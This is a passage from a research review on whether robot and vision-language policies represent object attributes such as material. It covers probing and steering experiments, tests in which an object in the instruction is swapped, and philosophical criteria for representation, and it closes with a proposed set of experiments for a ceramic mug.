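For object names, the ordinary probe agrees with the model more often than Decoder-as-a-Probe does, but it is much worse at changing the model's answer, so reading an attribute well evidently doesn't guarantee control over it. Decoder-as-a-Probe's directions also had fewer side effects. When De Senneville and colleagues set each method to a strength that flipped 40% of yes-or-no answers about attributes, the ordinary probe also changed the model's name for the object in 16.8% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Decoder-as-a-Probe.

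The approximation is rough when the model may answer with any word. For common attributes, it picked the same word as the model about a third of the time, though the model's word was among the approximation's top five in 64.7% of cases. The approximation also describes only how the model answers one particular question. A model might answer "ceramic" when asked about the material and never use that information for anything else.

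Indirect questions partly test whether the agent uses the attribute. In one example, the researchers asked what maintenance a wooden dock needed. The model first mentioned worn planks and rot, but after they steered the dock's material, presumably towards metal, it mentioned rust and corrosion. Steering the material had therefore changed the answer to a question about something else. However, these are selected examples, and de Senneville and colleagues note that when they steered several attributes at once, the results depended on the wording of the question.

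### Changing the input

The simplest test is to change one thing in the picture or the instruction, without altering the hidden states directly, and watch what the agent does. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the object in the instruction, for example from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk". Both objects were visible and within reach.

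The simulation tests covered four policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two that also learn to predict how a scene will change. The policies went to the object from the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, and to the object named in the new instruction in only 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went to the original object in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. A likely reason is that many robot datasets always pair a scene with the same task, so a policy can learn which object to pick up from the scene alone.

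The policies did respond to language, but hardly to the name of the object. On simulated tasks that vary the goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. On tasks that vary the object, replacing the nouns with random ones cut it only from 98.2% to 96.6%.

Jiang and colleagues then probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the object named in the changed instruction, and the probes were right almost every time. They conclude that the policies had encoded the right object even though they usually reached for the wrong one. But the probes received the average state of the instruction's words, and one of those words was "milk", so a probe that received only the list of words should do just as well. The high score shows that the policy had not lost the word, but not that it had connected the word to the carton on the table.

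A more informative probe would test whether the image vectors at the milk carton, or the states that produce the movement, identify the carton as the target. Jiang and colleagues found that after robot training, the states for the instruction varied more with the scene and less with the named object. This change may help explain the failure, but they do not claim that it caused the wrong choices.

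Changing the input shows what affects an agent's behaviour but not which hidden state is responsible. It can also change more than the researcher intended. For example, rewording an instruction lowered robots' success even though the object weighed the same. An agent may respond to an edited picture because it looks strange rather than because the attribute has changed. It helps to combine input changes with changes to hidden states. If changing a mug's colour in the picture changes the robot's choice, the researcher can put the hidden states from the original picture into the run with the edited picture and see whether the original choice returns.

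Guo, Li and colleagues surveyed 105 papers on agents that act in real or simulated surroundings in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026). They found that 97 of the papers reported at least one test that changed the relevant language content and measured the effect on behaviour. They also give two warnings that apply equally to attributes: a readable intermediate result need not affect the action, and success at the whole task does not show which part of the input produced it.

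### When a state counts as a representation

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups many philosophical accounts of representation under two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those during training. According to the use principle, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes provide evidence of information, while removal and steering provide evidence of use.

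One of Chalmers's examples is a network that learned to play Othello. Probes could decode from its hidden states which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed the state for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. He considers this result a stronger case for representation than the probe alone.

In the 2023 paper *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, the philosopher Harding proposed three requirements for a system's internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Harding included the third requirement because misrepresentation should explain why a system fails, just as representation should explain why it succeeds.

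The third requirement matters because a state could never misrepresent anything if representing meant only carrying information in the strict sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. A looser notion, such as correlation during training, allows for mistakes, because a state that usually occurs with ceramic mugs can also occur with a plastic one.

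*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's requirements tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects the error requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a condition a good theory should meet, not as something that determines what a state represents.

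Tying the claim to a task seems useful for object attributes, because a vision-language model may use a mug's material to answer a question while a robot policy built on that model does not use the material to move the mug. The error requirement is also practical, because the agent's mistakes can help distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions whenever the agent is right.

### "The agent represents the mug as ceramic"

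Suppose a probe on a robot policy outputs "ceramic" for a mug on the table. The three requirements call for three further experiments:

| Requirement | Experiment | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Show the policy ceramic and plastic mugs of similar shape and colour, with an instruction that says only "mug" | A probe tells them apart better than its controls do |
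| Use | Steer the state from ceramic towards plastic without changing the picture | The policy treats the mug differently in a task where material matters |
| Possible error | Show it a plastic mug that looks like glazed ceramic | The probe outputs "ceramic" and the policy treats the mug as ceramic |

The first experiment prevents the probe from succeeding merely by recognising mugs or by reading the word "ceramic" in the instruction.

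The second experiment needs a task where the material should affect the robot's behaviour. Picking up a mug may look the same whatever it is made of, so seeing no change after steering would mean little. A better task would be to put two mugs in front of the robot and ask for the one that could break. Steering the ceramic mug's state towards plastic should then make the policy less likely to choose it. Steering its colour, or moving the state the same distance in random directions, should have much less effect. The direction should come from average states as well as from the probe, because the probes' directions worked badly on Qwen and Gemma.

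In the third experiment, the probe may output "ceramic" for the imitation while the policy treats it as unbreakable. In that case, the information the probe reads probably doesn't guide the policy's choice. If the policy also treats the imitation as breakable ceramic, a representation of "ceramic" would explain its mistake.

Current robot policies have not passed this series of tests for material. Xu's labels came from the objects' names, so they couldn't distinguish a ceramic mug from a plastic one. The evidence is stronger for visible colour, since the policies that Kachaev and colleagues tested usually acted on it correctly.

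Even a policy that passed all three tests might represent something slightly different from "ceramic". Chalmers notes that theories based on use often don't determine exactly what a state represents. "Shiny", "heavy for its size" and "breakable" would all fit many ceramic mugs. Adding a matte ceramic mug, a shiny steel one and a glass one would help distinguish these possibilities. If the state and the handling are the same for glass and both kinds of ceramic, but different for steel, "breakable" is a better description than "ceramic".
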